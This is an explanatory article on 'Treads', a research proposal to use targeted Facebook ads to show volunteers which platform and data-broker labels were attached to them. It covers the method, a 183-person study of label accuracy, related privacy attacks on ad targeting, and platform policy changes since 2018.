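# Treads: Using Targeted Ads to Show People What a Platform Has Recorded About Them

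## What Facebook offered advertisers and what it told users

A Tread, short for "transparency-enhancing advertisement", is a targeted ad that tells the people who receive it how the advertiser selected them. Giridhari Venkatadri and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University and Krishna Gummadi of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems proposed the idea in *Treads*, a paper for the HotNets networking workshop in November 2018. For example, if an ad goes only to people whom Facebook has labelled with a certain net worth, and its text names that label, anyone who sees the ad learns that Facebook has applied the label to them.

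The three researchers were responding to a gap in what Facebook disclosed in 2017 and 2018. Advertisers could choose among labels covering income, purchases, politics and family life, but users could look up only some of the labels attached to them. *How Facebook ads target you* (Ortutay, 2018) reported that Facebook took in $40 billion from advertising in 2017, second only to Google.

### How an advertiser chose an audience

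Anyone with a Facebook account could buy ads. The buyer set a location, age range, gender and language, and could then narrow the audience by attributes, the labels Facebook attached to users. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018), whose authors include all three proposers of Treads, collected the full list of attributes. The list for the United States had 1,121, sorted into demographics, interests and behaviours, and included new parents, people in an open relationship and people likely to engage in conservative politics. Facebook had worked out 614 of them itself from users' profiles, the pages they liked, the apps they installed and the outside websites they visited that carried a Facebook button or tracking code. Advertisers could also type in a word to search for further interests, which the researchers did not try to count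 because Facebook had millions of pages to base them on.

An attribute was either true or false of a given user, so advertisers could combine attributes with simple logic. Speicher, Andreou and colleagues, in *Targeted Advertising on Social Media*, a set of lecture slides from the same research group, give the usual form: lists of alternatives joined by OR, the lists themselves joined by AND, and exclusions marked by NOT. A company selling prams might have written:

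(expectant parents OR new parents) AND (interest in shopping) AND NOT (parents with teenagers)

The formula picks out people who are expecting a child or have just had one, who like shopping, and who have no teenagers at home.

From 2012, Facebook offered a second way to target ads, the custom audience. The advertiser supplied a list of people, typically as email addresses, phone numbers, or names with ZIP codes. Facebook matched the list against its accounts and showed the ad to the people it found. It gave the advertiser an estimate of how many people had matched, but did not reveal which accounts were theirs. A custom audience could also consist of people who had visited the advertiser's website, installed its app or interacted with its Facebook page. Advertisers could combine any of these audiences with attributes from the menu.

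Belonging to the audience only made a person eligible to see the ad. Many advertisers wanted the same people, and Facebook ran an auction among their ads. In a guide for advertisers, Facebook described the ranking as a sum:

total value = (advertiser's bid × estimated action rate) + user value

The estimated action rate was the probability that showing the ad to a given person would produce the result the advertiser wanted, such as a click. User value covered the ad's quality, how people had reacted to it and how often it had been repeated. The ad with the highest total won the auction. A high bid improved an ad's chances but did not guarantee that it would be shown, so a person could have an attribute for years without seeing a particular ad aimed at people with that attribute.

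### Data from outside Facebook

The remaining 507 attributes on the American menu, about 45% of the total, came from data brokers. Data brokers compile personal data, much of it from offline records such as voter rolls, vehicle registries and shop loyalty cards, and sell it to marketers, banks, insurers and political campaigns. Facebook called the brokers' attributes "partner categories" and offered them until October 2018. Datalogix, by then part of Oracle, supplied 350 of them and Acxiom 128. Epsilon, Experian and unnamed providers supplied the other 29.

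Most of this material concerned money and shopping, which Facebook would have had trouble working out from likes and clicks. Advertisers could select people by their liquid assets, in nine bands from under $25,000 to over $3 million. They could also select people by how many lines of credit they had, whether they paid mostly in cash, how old their car was, or whether they bought pain relief. The investigative newsroom ProPublica went through a longer list of 29,000 categories for its December 2016 article *Facebook Doesn’t Tell Users Everything It Really Knows About Them* and found that nearly 600 came from brokers, including one for frequent shoppers at dollar stores.

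To attach broker data to the right accounts, Facebook turned each user's phone number, email address and other identifiers into scrambled codes called hashes. It sent the hashes to the brokers and requested every marketing segment they had for that person. *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) used the audience estimates that Facebook gave advertisers to measure how often this worked. Of about 210 million American users advertisers could reach, 190 million had at least one broker attribute. Around 77% had an income label and 68% a net worth label.

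### What users could see

Facebook gave users two kinds of explanation. A button beside each ad, marked "Why am I seeing this?", opened a statement of why the user was shown that ad, which researchers call an ad explanation. The Ad Preferences page listed interests and other attributes that Facebook had assigned to the user, along with advertisers connected to them. For interests, it also gave a reason, such as the user having liked a related page. A statement of which attributes the platform holds and how it inferred them is a data explanation.

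An ad explanation describes a choice the advertiser made, while a data explanation describes what the platform has recorded about the user, whether or not any advertiser has used it.

The Ad Preferences page did not show broker data. ProPublica asked readers to send in the categories Facebook showed them and collected more than 52,000, none of which were broker categories. Steve Satterfield, a privacy manager at Facebook, told ProPublica that the company treated these categories differently because the brokers generally offered them on many advertising platforms. Facebook also pointed out that the button on an ad showed when the advertiser had used outside data, though not which data. Users who objected to the use of broker data could contact the brokers.

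This was a lot to ask of users. Datalogix required a written request by post with a copy of a government-issued identity document. Acxiom required the last four digits of a person's social security number before showing them their data. Julia Angwin, one of the ProPublica reporters, had tried to opt out of as many brokers as she could in 2013. She found 92 that accepted opt-outs, 65 of which required identification, and failed to remove her data from most of them.

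### Testing the explanations

Andreou and colleagues wrote a Chrome extension to measure how much the two disclosures left out. It recorded every ad a volunteer saw on Facebook, fetched the ad's explanation, and copied the volunteer's Ad Preferences page once a day. Thirty-five people, mostly the researchers' co-workers and relatives, installed the extension, and it collected 26,173 ads.

Those ads alone could not show whether the explanations matched the targeting, since only the advertisers knew what targeting they had chosen. So the researchers ran 135 campaigns aimed at their own volunteers, with bland ads recommending a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice, and compared the explanations with the targeting formulas they had entered. To reach such a small group, they bid €25 per thousand showings when Facebook suggested €7 to €8. Campaigns with very small audiences often failed, so they also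 mixed the volunteers into lists of strangers drawn from public voter records and French phone numbers. Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

In 79 of these campaigns, the researchers required two or three attributes at once, but every explanation named exactly one. The choice seemed to follow a rule. When two attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, the explanation named the one that more Facebook users had. For example, it named video games (915 million users) rather than photography (659 million). This held in all 52 explanations from 23 campaigns. When the types differed, demographics took precedence over interests, interests over custom audiences, and custom audiences over behaviours.

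Exclusions did not appear in the explanations for the three campaigns that used them. Explanations also included criteria the advertiser had never chosen. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, yet the explanations suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near a particular place, which was the volunteer's own location. Andreou and colleagues classed these explanations as misleading, though they did not think Facebook intended to deceive anyone.

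When an advertiser used broker data, Facebook's explanation named the broker but not the attribute. The researchers targeted volunteers on Acxiom attributes in three campaigns, and each time the explanation mentioned only an audience based on data from Acxiom. Another 78 explanations in the wider collection had the same form. A user who read one could not tell whether the advertiser had chosen them for their savings or their taste in breakfast cereal. Similarly, Facebook told users in custom audiences that they were on a customer list, but not whether the advertiser had uploaded their email address or their phone number.

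The volunteers' Ad Preferences pages also showed no attributes from data brokers. The pages listed between 4 and 893 attributes, with a median of 153. To check that advertisers could still use broker attributes to target these volunteers, the researchers tried six and succeeded with two. Facebook's terms allowed it to widen an advertiser's audience, so the researchers counted a success only when a volunteer received the ad and its explanation mentioned the broker.

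The page gave little detail even about Facebook's own attributes. About 97% of the reasons it gave were vague, mentioning that a user had liked a page or clicked on an ad but not which one. It also kept no history, although around 4% of a user's attributes changed on an average day.

The study drew on 35 acquaintances of the researchers, most of them in Europe, so it does not establish how often explanations misled Facebook users in general. It does show that explanations are not always complete, since one counterexample is enough and the researchers had dozens. The evidence for the rule about the most common attribute is weaker. The researchers inferred it from outside Facebook, and said their results suggested it but did not prove it.

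If the rule was right, advertisers could easily hide some of their targeting. Facebook offered an attribute for people whose activity aligned with "Hispanic multicultural affinity". An advertiser targeting that group could also require that people use Facebook on a mobile device. Some two billion people did, so the audience would hardly shrink. Both attributes were behaviours and mobile use was far more common, so the explanation shown to users would mention only mobile use. Adding a demographic attribute would have worked too. When Speicher and colleagues targeted people who were both millennials and expats, the explanation mentioned only millennials.

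Advertisers needed fewer tricks to hide that they were excluding a group, because Facebook's ad explanations did not show exclusions. In 2016, ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories that excluded African-Americans, Hispanics and Asian-Americans. Facebook then promised an automated system to help it spot illegal discrimination.

Speicher and colleagues note that a full formula could overwhelm users and might be a business secret. These are reasons to keep an explanation short, but not to name the most common attribute. Andreou and colleagues point out that if 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have another, the rare one tells a person much more about why they in particular saw the ad. The same single sentence could have named the rarest attribute, or the one people regard as most sensitive.

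Even a better-worded button would have depended on Facebook's willingness to provide it. Venkatadri, Mislove and Gummadi departed from the earlier study by arguing in *Treads* that outsiders could use the advertising system itself to force disclosure. An independent organisation, which they called a transparency provider, would sign up willing users and buy ads aimed at them. The users would learn what the platform had recorded about them, and the provider would learn no more about them than from running an ordinary ad.

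The idea relies on the fact that Facebook withheld broker data from the people it described, but had to use that data whenever an advertiser paid it to. Before October 2018, an advertiser could target people with more than $3 million in liquid assets, but Facebook had no page where users could check whether it had put them in that group.

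## How a Tread reveals an attribute

A Tread campaign starts with volunteers, who must do something that lets the transparency provider target ads to them, such as visiting its website or giving it an email address. When Venkatadri and colleagues used Treads in their data broker study, they asked participants to like the study's Facebook page, then targeted ads to those who did.

The provider then buys a control ad, which goes to every participant, and a set of attribute ads, each of which goes only to participants with one particular label. The audience for an attribute ad might be:

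(people who like the provider's page) AND (liquid assets over $3 million)

Facebook knows which participants fit this formula, though the provider does not, and it enters the ad into auctions only when one of them is browsing. The provider can write the label in the ad openly or in a code. Venkatadri and colleagues bought 507 attribute ads, one for each data broker label that Facebook offered advertisers in the United States.

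### What participants can conclude

If a participant sees both the control ad and an attribute ad, Facebook has labeled them with that attribute. The attribute ad alone would be enough to show this. The control ad helps interpret cases where the attribute ad does not appear.

This conclusion depends on the provider describing its targeting honestly and on Facebook showing the ad only to users who match that targeting. Facebook could widen an advertiser's audience, so a participant might see an ad without matching its targeting. For broker attributes, participants could check, as Andreou and colleagues did, whether the ad's explanation named the broker. A Tread also shows only what Facebook has on record, which may be wrong, so someone with little money might see the ad for people with over $3 million.

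If a participant sees the control ad but not the attribute ad, the result is inconclusive. Facebook may not have given them the label, or it may have and the attribute ad lost its auctions. The control ad shows that the participant used Facebook during the campaign and that the provider's bid was high enough to reach them at least once. The missing attribute ad therefore makes it less likely that they have the label, but how much less depends on how reliably the ads arrive.

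For example, suppose that an ad reaches 80% of the people eligible for it. This figure is only an assumption. Around 100 million of the 210 million Americans whom advertisers could reach had the label "coupon users", so a randomly chosen user had about a 48% chance of having it. If they see the control ad but not the coupon ad, the chance that they have the label falls to:

(0.48 × 0.2) ÷ (0.48 × 0.2 + 0.52) ≈ 0.16

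The 0.2 is the chance that an eligible person misses the ad. If the provider runs the coupon ad again, the chance that an eligible person misses it both times is about 4%, provided that the two misses are independent. They might not be, since whatever kept the person from seeing the ad the first time could do so again.

Rare labels are harder to rule out. Andreou and colleagues found that campaigns often failed when the audience was smaller than 20. A control ad that goes to several hundred participants has a much larger audience than that, but an attribute ad may not. About 2.7 million American Facebook users, or 1.3% of those advertisers could reach, were in the band for liquid assets over $3 million. If participants resembled American users overall, a provider would need roughly 1,600 of them to expect 20 in that band. With fewer participants, those in the band could receive the control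 ad but never the ad about their wealth, however high the bid.

A participant who sees neither ad learns nothing about the label. They may not have opened Facebook that week, or other advertisers may have outbid the provider every time.

Because advertisers could also exclude people with an attribute, a provider could get firmer evidence that a label is absent. It could buy a second ad for participants who do not have the label:

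(people who like the provider's page) AND NOT (coupon users)

Anyone who sees this ad learns that Facebook has not labelled them a coupon user, and anyone who sees neither this ad nor the coupon ad knows that the test failed. However, the provider has to set up twice as many ads. Each participant is also eligible for one ad per label, including the hundreds they do not have, and the provider has to pay for each showing.

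### Nine bands of liquid assets

Some labels are mutually exclusive, such as the nine bands of liquid assets. A provider that wants to reveal a participant's band can buy nine ads, one for each. A participant in the fifth band, from $250,000 to $499,000, is eligible for only one of them. If that ad arrives, they know their band. If no ad arrives, they cannot tell whether the ad was not delivered or they have no label. The label is often missing, since only 38.5% of the Americans whom advertisers could reach had a liquid-assets label.

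Advertisers could join attributes with OR, so it is also possible to cover the nine bands with four ads. The provider numbers the bands from 1 to 9 and writes each number in binary, as a sum of 8, 4, 2 and 1. It then buys one ad for each of those four values and aims it at every band whose sum includes that value. The ad for the value 4, for example, goes to:

(people who like the provider's page) AND (band 4 OR band 5 OR band 6 OR band 7)

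Participants add up the values on the ads they see.

| Band | Liquid assets | Ads the participant should see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $25,000 | 1 |
| 2 | $25,000 to $49,999 | 2 |
| 3 | $50,000 to $99,999 | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | $100,000 to $249,000 | 4 |
| 5 | $250,000 to $499,000 | 4 and 1 |
| 6 | $500,000 to $1 million | 4 and 2 |
| 7 | $1 million to $2 million | 4, 2 and 1 |
| 8 | $2 million to $3 million | 8 |
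| 9 | Over $3 million | 8 and 1 |

The savings grow with the number of bands. Covering *n* bands, while reserving a total of zero for people who have no label, takes log₂(*n* + 1) ads, rounded up. A hundred bands would need seven ads.

A missing ad can now produce a wrong answer. A participant in band 5 should see the ads for 4 and 1. If the ad for 1 loses its auctions, the total is 4, and the participant concludes that Facebook has put them in the band below. If the ad for 4 is missing instead, the total is 1, and someone labelled as having at least $250,000 concludes that they are labelled as having under $25,000. The control ad does not reveal the error, because the participant would receive it either way. If each ad independently reaches 80% of the people eligible for it, a participant in band 5 gets the right answer 64% of the time, a wrong band 32% of the time and no ad at all 4% of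 the time. With nine separate ads, they would get the right answer 80% of the time and never a wrong one.

A slightly longer code avoids this problem. Five ads form ten different pairs, enough to give every band its own. Everyone with a liquid-assets label should then see exactly two ads, so anyone who sees only one knows that the other is missing.

Either code saves the provider work but not money, because Facebook charged for showing ads, not for creating them, at least for advertisers who paid by the impression (one showing of an ad to one person). A participant in band 7 has to see three ads with the binary code, compared with at most one if the provider runs nine separate ads.

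### Cost and the first demonstration

Andreou and colleagues usually bid €25 per thousand impressions, or 2.5 cents each, which gives a rough estimate of the cost. The median participant in the data broker study had four broker attributes. If such a person sees four attribute ads and the control ad once each, the provider pays at most 12.5 cents for the five impressions, or about 4 cents at the lower bid that Facebook suggested. Ads for labels that no participant has cost nothing, because Facebook never shows them. Repeat showings would raise the cost, and neither figure includes the labour of setting up hundreds of ads or recruiting participants.

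*Treads* describes a very small trial of the method in 2018. The researchers acted as a transparency provider and ran Facebook ads aimed at one of themselves. The ads revealed hidden broker data, such as net worth.

A test with one subject is enough to show that the method can work. Facebook accepted and delivered the ads, and the subject learned something that the Ad Preferences page did not show. But the test provides little evidence of how often Treads reach the intended people or whether the labels are accurate. It also does not show that Facebook would tolerate a provider with thousands of participants. The subject was a researcher who knew which ads to look for, while an ordinary user might scroll past them.

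The demonstration could not test the method's privacy either, since the people buying the ads already knew whom they were aimed at.

### What the provider can learn

The proposers claim that a provider learns no more from a Tread than from an ordinary ad. Facebook gives advertisers totals for ordinary ads. If a provider with 500 participants targets an ad at those with a certain net worth, Facebook might report that the ad reached 40 people. The provider then knows that at least 40 participants have the label, but not which ones.

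However, this comparison is with ordinary ads, which can reveal quite a lot. Platforms also break their totals down by age, gender and location. If the report shows a view from a woman over 55 in Ohio, and only one participant fits that description, the provider has learned her label without trying to.

An advertiser can also do this on purpose. In *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, Korolova (2011) worked out the age of a friend who had hidden her birthday from everyone else on Facebook. The friend was the only person at her workplace who had gone to her college. In 2010, Korolova bought ads aimed at women with that employer and college, identical except that each targeted a different age from 33 to 37. Facebook reported impressions only for the ad aimed at 35-year-olds, and the friend was 35. The experiment cost a few cents, and the friend did not have to click on the ad or even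 notice it. Korolova used the same method to correctly infer the sexual orientation of a woman who was not her friend and had made that information visible only to friends.

Like Treads, the ads in Korolova's attack combine a known audience with an unknown attribute, and their delivery shows whether the attribute applies. A Tread gives the answer to the person who sees it, while Korolova's attack gives it to the advertiser, who can get it from the performance report because the audience contains only one person.

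Korolova told Facebook about the attack on 13 July 2010. A week later, Facebook changed its system, which made the attack much harder in practice but still possible in principle. According to Gawker's *How Facebook's Targeted Ads Revealed One User's Sexuality*, Facebook began requiring an audience of at least 20 people, and an attacker could get around this by creating 20 fake profiles with the target's characteristics. In 2018, Faizullabhoy and Korolova showed that Facebook's advertising system still allowed privacy violations and ads that reached a single person without that person's knowledge.

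A dishonest transparency provider could do the same to its participants. If it had their names or email addresses, it might find this easier than a stranger would. But Korolova's targets had not signed up for anything, so people who avoid Treads are exposed to the same attack from any advertiser who knows enough about them. This supports the Treads paper's claim but makes it less reassuring.

Signing people up creates a further risk, because advertisers could learn things from a custom audience before buying an ad. *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting*, a set of slides by Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues on work from 2018, describes how to get around the rounding in Facebook's audience estimates. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as an email address.) In one example, a list of 50 people gives an estimate of 40. The attacker adds records until one more match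 would push the estimate up to 50, then adds the victim's details. If the estimate rises to 50, the victim's details match a Facebook account.

A variation on this trick showed whether a person was already on a list, because Facebook did not count anyone twice. An attacker could work out an active user's phone number one digit at a time by uploading lists of all the numbers with a given digit in a given position. The researchers could also identify visitors to a website they controlled. This matters for Treads because visiting a web page looks like an anonymous way to sign up. The researchers reported the attacks to Facebook, which added a mitigation.

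Advertisers can exploit a more recent leak without using any tricks. For *Reckless Designs and Broken Promises*, Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2026) bought ads on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram to see what advertisers could learn about people who responded. The researchers explained the experiment in the ads and targeted all American adults so that a response would not reveal anything sensitive.

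The researchers ran the TikTok ad in December 2025. It got 11,667 views, two comments and one like, and TikTok showed them the names and profile pictures of the two commenters but not of the person who liked it. In January 2026, they ran a nearly identical ad through Meta, which showed it to about 13,755 accounts on Facebook and 17,546 on Instagram. They could identify all four people who reacted to it on Facebook. On Instagram, they could see who had written 10 of the 11 comments and who had left 8 of the 14 reactions. Some of these people had private accounts.

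A person who taps "like" on an ordinary ad tells the advertiser that they fit its targeting. Liking a Tread does the same, but a Tread targets exactly one attribute, which may be as sensitive as net worth. Few people responded to the test ads. On Facebook, for example, only 4 of the 13,755 accounts did. Treads might well get more responses, since people who learn that a data broker has misjudged their income may want to say so. A participant who reacts to several Treads would also give the provider several entries from their profile.

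A provider can reduce these risks through ad design. TikTok lets advertisers turn comments off, but Kieserman and colleagues did not have that option on their Meta account. A provider on Meta would therefore have to warn participants not to comment on or react to attribute ads. It could invite comments on the control ad instead. Every participant is eligible for that ad, so a comment on it reveals only that the person signed up.

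The ad should also contain the whole message, without a link to more information. Korolova pointed out that an advertiser can infer things about a person from a click. If a participant follows a link in a Tread about net worth, the provider can tell that this visitor to its website has that label. In the data broker study, participants did not need to click because Venkatadri and colleagues gave them a browser extension that recognised the ads and stored their code numbers on the participant's own computer. The researchers did collect data about individuals, through a later survey that asked participants about their labels.

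Large audiences also make it more likely that Facebook will deliver the ads and harder for the provider to trace a total back to one person. But the provider decides how narrowly to target each ad, and participants cannot see the full targeting formula. They have to trust the provider not to narrow an ad's audience by adding criteria such as an employer and a college.

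## The study of 183 people and Facebook's power to block the method

In 2018, Venkatadri and colleagues used Treads on people outside their own team to find out how often data brokers' labels were right. There was little earlier evidence. One journalist had obtained records from Oracle and Acxiom and found that more than 70% of the attributes in each were wrong. For a white paper, the consultancy Deloitte had asked 107 of its American employees to check 30 attributes, but the attributes came from one broker's website for consumers, and such sites showed only part of what brokers held. With Treads, the researchers could ask people about the labels that advertisers were using.

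The researchers recruited 300 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The invitation described a study of people's reactions to their Facebook information and did not mention data brokers. Participants received $2 for installing the browser extension and then used Facebook as usual. After a month, 231 still had the extension working, and 183 completed a survey for another $8. These payments came to about $2,000, probably far more than the ads cost.

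Early in the experiment, in August 2018, the researchers found that 120 of the 507 broker attributes no longer worked. Most of these came from Acxiom and covered topics such as net worth and investments. Facebook had replaced each of the 120 with a similar attribute from an unnamed source, so the researchers bought another 120 Treads for the replacements.

The survey mixed the broker labels revealed by the Treads with labels from each participant's Ad Preferences page, without marking which were which. Each participant saw at most 30 labels, including no more than 25 from brokers. They rated each label on a four-step scale from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate" and could skip any they did not want to discuss.

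### How accurate the labels were

Participants rated 1,432 broker labels, calling 40.5% not at all accurate and 40.6% completely accurate. The results table from Venkatadri and colleagues shows that participants rated Facebook's own labels as more accurate.

| Type of label | Ratings | Not at all accurate | Completely accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from Facebook | 3,464 | 25.3% | 51.7% |
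| All labels from brokers | 1,432 | 40.5% | 40.6% |
| Purchases | 541 | 26.1% | 48.2% |
| Spending methods | 141 | 35.5% | 56.0% |
| Home ownership, type and value | 111 | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| Income, net worth and liquid assets | 53 | 47.2% | 26.4% |
| Investments | 50 | 56.0% | 26.0% |
| Cars | 252 | 60.7% | 26.6% |
| Company size and industry | 48 | 66.7% | 18.8% |

About a quarter of the labels for income, net worth and liquid assets were completely accurate. Some of the others were close, but one participant described a label as wrong by an order of magnitude. Nine people said they had less in liquid assets than the amount on their label, and three said they had more. Two of the nine added that their whole family might have that much. The 47.2% figure is based on 53 ratings, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

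A few labels were badly wrong. One unemployed student was labeled a top-level executive, and several people who did not drink were labeled as likely to buy alcohol.

Outdated data explained only some of the errors. When participants rated a broker label as less than completely accurate, the survey asked whether it would have described them better in the past. They answered "yes" or "probably yes" for 24% of these labels. Two people, for example, had bought certain children's foods when they had children at home or looked after them.

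More than 90% of the participants with broker labels had at least one that was not at all accurate, and for the median participant about 40% of the labels were not at all accurate. The researchers had expected the errors to be concentrated among a few people, since a broker that confused two people with the same name might be wrong in nearly everything it held about one of them.

The totals are an imperfect comparison of brokers and Facebook, because the two sets of labels covered different things. People can more easily agree that they are interested in a topic than that they own a particular make of car. Participants also saw a description of each broker label, but only the name of each Facebook label. Brokers may well have been less accurate, but some of the difference could come from the kinds of claims they made.

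The paper's margin of error for the overall broker figure, 2.5 percentage points, is also probably too small because it treats the 1,432 ratings as independent. They came from only about 112 people, and one person's labels may share a source of error.

Some of the wrong labels may have correctly described someone else, if Facebook had matched a broker's record to the wrong account. Venkatadri and colleagues think this was rare because Facebook matched people by unique identifiers. Whether the error came from the broker or the matching matters for judging brokers, but it doesn't change what advertisers could use, since Facebook sold them access to the student as an executive in either case.

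The paper also warns that such errors could matter in credit and background checks, but the study tested marketing labels on Facebook and did not examine any decisions about loans or jobs.

### What the Treads missed

The Treads revealed at least one broker label to about 61% of the 183 participants, but the same paper estimated that over 90% of the American users that advertisers could reach had one. At that rate, about 166 participants would have had a label, roughly 54 more than the study found.

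Some Treads may have lost their auctions. Others may have appeared without being recorded, because an early version of the extension had a bug and failed to scan some participants' Facebook home pages. The extension also worked only in Chrome, so it would have missed any Tread that a participant saw in Facebook's phone app.

The participants may also have had fewer broker labels than other users. About 82% were under 45, compared with 62% of the users advertisers could reach, and brokers generally had data on fewer young people. But age can explain only part of the gap. Even if the roughly 23% of participants under 25 had no broker labels and the rest matched the national rate, the study should have found labels for about 70% of the sample.

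The national estimate was also more than a year old. The researchers collected the attribute lists behind it in April 2017, and by August 2018 Facebook was already winding down its arrangements with brokers. Brokers may have been supplying less data by then, though the paper offers no evidence on this.

The number of financial labels is another sign of how much was missing. If the participants had resembled American users as a whole, they would have had about 335 labels for income, net worth and liquid assets in total, but the survey collected 53 ratings. Skipped questions and the limit of 25 broker labels per person would explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, since the median participant had only four broker labels to rate.

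The study cannot separate these explanations. The number of participants who received the control ad would help, but the paper does not report it.

The missing labels do less damage to the accuracy results. An undelivered ad keeps a label out of the survey whether the label is right or wrong, so the percentages would be biased only if Facebook delivered ads for accurate labels more or less reliably than ads for inaccurate ones. The missing labels are a more serious problem for the participants, because someone who received no attribute ads could easily have had several broker labels.

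### Coded ads and the policy on personal attributes

Each ad in the study identified an attribute by a number hidden in a bland sentence, because Venkatadri and colleagues thought that naming the attribute might break Facebook's advertising policies. The ad for attribute 852, for example, might read "We have 8 and 52 ideas. Stay tuned." The extension picked out the number, and the survey later showed the participant the attribute it stood for.

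This made Treads harder to use. A person who saw the ad without the extension would learn nothing from it. A provider could instead give participants a list of the codes, but participants would have to spot each ad among everything else on Facebook and look up its code.

Besides getting the ads past the policy, the code kept the labels out of them. This helped because the researchers worried that people who unexpectedly saw their personal details in an ad might consider it a violation of their privacy. For the same reason, they showed the ads only to people who had signed a consent form.

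Facebook's parent company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, gives a similar reason for its restrictions. Meta's *Privacy Violations and Personal Attributes*, as it stood in June 2026, says that ads that make assumptions about people may be "intrusive, unsettling or inaccurate". It forbids ads that assert or imply personal attributes such as race, religion, sexual orientation, health or voting status, and ads that imply knowledge of a user's financial information.

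A single word can make an ad unacceptable. An advertiser may write "Meet seniors" but not "Meet other seniors", which implies that the reader is a senior. An advertiser may also invite people to learn about voter registration, but may not tell them that their own registration is incomplete according to records.

A Tread that openly stated someone's net worth would clearly break these rules. It is less clear how they would apply to one about breakfast cereal, an attribute the policy does not list. Meta allows broad references to some other attributes, such as calling someone a New Yorker, but it also says that ads cannot share a user's personal attributes.

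The policy has no exception for people who have asked to see this information. Such an exception would address most of Meta's stated concern, since an ad is less likely to unsettle someone who signed up for it. Meta would need a way to check that everyone in the audience had consented, though.

Facebook might also reject coded Treads, because its policy covers indirect assertions as well as direct ones. A reviewer who saw one ad about 8 and 52 ideas would have little reason to reject it. But a provider has to run hundreds of nearly identical ads, each aimed at a different label, and Facebook could spot the pattern because it can see both the text and the targeting.

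In 2021, the messaging service Signal said it had tried to run openly worded ads of this kind. *The Instagram ads Facebook won't show you* (junh3, 2021), a post on Signal's blog, described ads that would list some of the information Facebook had used to target the viewer. One sample addressed a newlywed pilates instructor in La Jolla, California, who read parenting blogs and was thinking about LGBTQ adoption. According to the post, Facebook disabled Signal's advertising account in response.

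Facebook denied this. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told the technology news site BGR that the post was a stunt and that Signal had never set the ads to run. He said Facebook had disabled the account for a few days in early March over an unrelated payments problem. CPO Magazine's *Signal Buys Instagram Ads To Highlight Facebook’s Invasive Data Collection* noted that one of Signal's own screenshots covered 1 to 4 March, which fits Facebook's dates. Signal maintained that Facebook had disabled the account because of the ads, and the magazine could not establish who was right.

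Even if Signal never submitted the ads, Osborne's statement shows that Facebook was willing, at least in public, to accept some ads that told people about their targeting. He said that Facebook would have rejected a couple of Signal's ads for asserting a medical condition or sexual orientation, but that any that followed the rules could have run. Unlike the ads in the Treads proposal, Signal's would have gone to strangers who had not asked for them.

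### The end of partner categories

A provider can try to evade a ban on certain wording by using a code, but it cannot target an attribute that the platform no longer offers. On 28 March 2018, Facebook announced in *Shutting Down Partner Categories* that it would end partner categories over six months, saying that this would help improve people's privacy. Axios' *Facebook shutting down third-party ad targeting tool* (2018) called it Facebook's most tangible product change since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles.

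Facebook removed the categories in October, and *Treads* appeared on 15 November. The data broker study followed in May 2019. By the time other organisations could read about the method, they could no longer use it to reveal the broker labels on Facebook's menu.

There is no sign that Treads prompted the decision, which Facebook announced more than seven months before the paper appeared. The withdrawal did not require Facebook to tell users which labels it had been selling.

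The trade publication AdExchanger explained that a company could still buy data directly from a broker and use it to target ads on Facebook. A transparency provider could in theory do the same, but it would need a contract with the broker. If the broker handed over its records, the provider would also learn participants' labels before showing any ads, which would remove the main privacy benefit of Treads.

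### Can Treads force transparency?

*Treads* says in its abstract that the method "can force transparency upon online advertising platforms". This is true in a limited sense. A platform can stop Treads from revealing a label by no longer selling it, but then the platform loses whatever advertisers would have paid for it.

That loss can be significant. Axios expected the end of partner categories to affect Facebook's business, but Facebook still ended them. AdExchanger later reported that Acxiom had acknowledged a multimillion-dollar loss of revenue.

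A platform can also reject the ads or close the provider's account, which is much cheaper. A study with 183 participants brings in so little advertising money that Facebook would hardly notice losing it. The main downside would be bad publicity. BGR thought Signal had won its dispute whichever side was telling the truth, because the argument drew attention to Facebook's data collection. But a platform willing to put up with criticism can still block Treads, so "force" is too strong a word.

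Venkatadri and colleagues acknowledged that their broker study was no longer possible on Facebook. They said the method would still work elsewhere, such as on Twitter, which offered similar categories from Acxiom and Oracle.

This example soon became weaker because Twitter announced in August 2019 that it would stop integrating data from Acxiom, Oracle, Epsilon and other providers, according to Ad Age's *Twitter drops third-party data providers*. AdExchanger reported that the change would take effect early in 2020, and that advertisers could still bring in data they had bought themselves, subject to Twitter's approval.

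It is unclear how much broker data remains on the platform, now called X. In June 2026, an X help page still said that partners such as Acxiom and Epsilon created audiences for advertisers based on household income and past purchases. The page may be out of date, since it also lists Datalogix, which Oracle had acquired years earlier. It could also refer to audiences that advertisers arrange directly with brokers. To find out, a provider would have to open an advertising account and see which labels it could select.

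The researchers also replied that Treads could reveal what platforms themselves had worked out about users. The end of partner categories did not affect this use, though it still depends on the platform accepting the ads.

No later trial of Treads on a group of users has been found. As of March 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery's page for *Treads* listed seven citing works, including the data broker study. A new trial on Facebook might reveal less, since Meta has moved towards AI-mediated targeting that does not require advertisers to choose detailed criteria (Castleman and Korolova, 2024).

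## Platforms' own ad explanations since 2018

People would need Treads less if platforms directly showed them the data recorded about them. Facebook has expanded its ad explanations several times since 2018, and European law now requires platforms to explain each ad they show. By 2025, the button beside a Facebook ad gave more detail than in 2018, but most of that detail concerned age and location. The explanations also covered only the labels behind ads the user was shown.

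### Facebook's changes in 2019 and 2023

Facebook started with custom audiences. According to Privacy International's *Facebook expands advertising transparency*, from 28 February 2019 users could see when someone had uploaded their contact details, whether the uploader was the brand or one of its partners, and when the uploader had shared access. In March, Facebook announced in *Why Am I Seeing This?* (2019) that it would give more detail about ads that relied on such lists.

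The largest change came in July. Thulasi (2019), a Facebook product manager, wrote in *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads* that the button had highlighted one or two of the "most relevant" reasons. Tests by Andreou and colleagues had suggested that Facebook favoured the most common attribute. Thulasi wrote that the button would now show more of the targeting, including the interests or categories that matched the user with the ad, and make clearer where the information came from.

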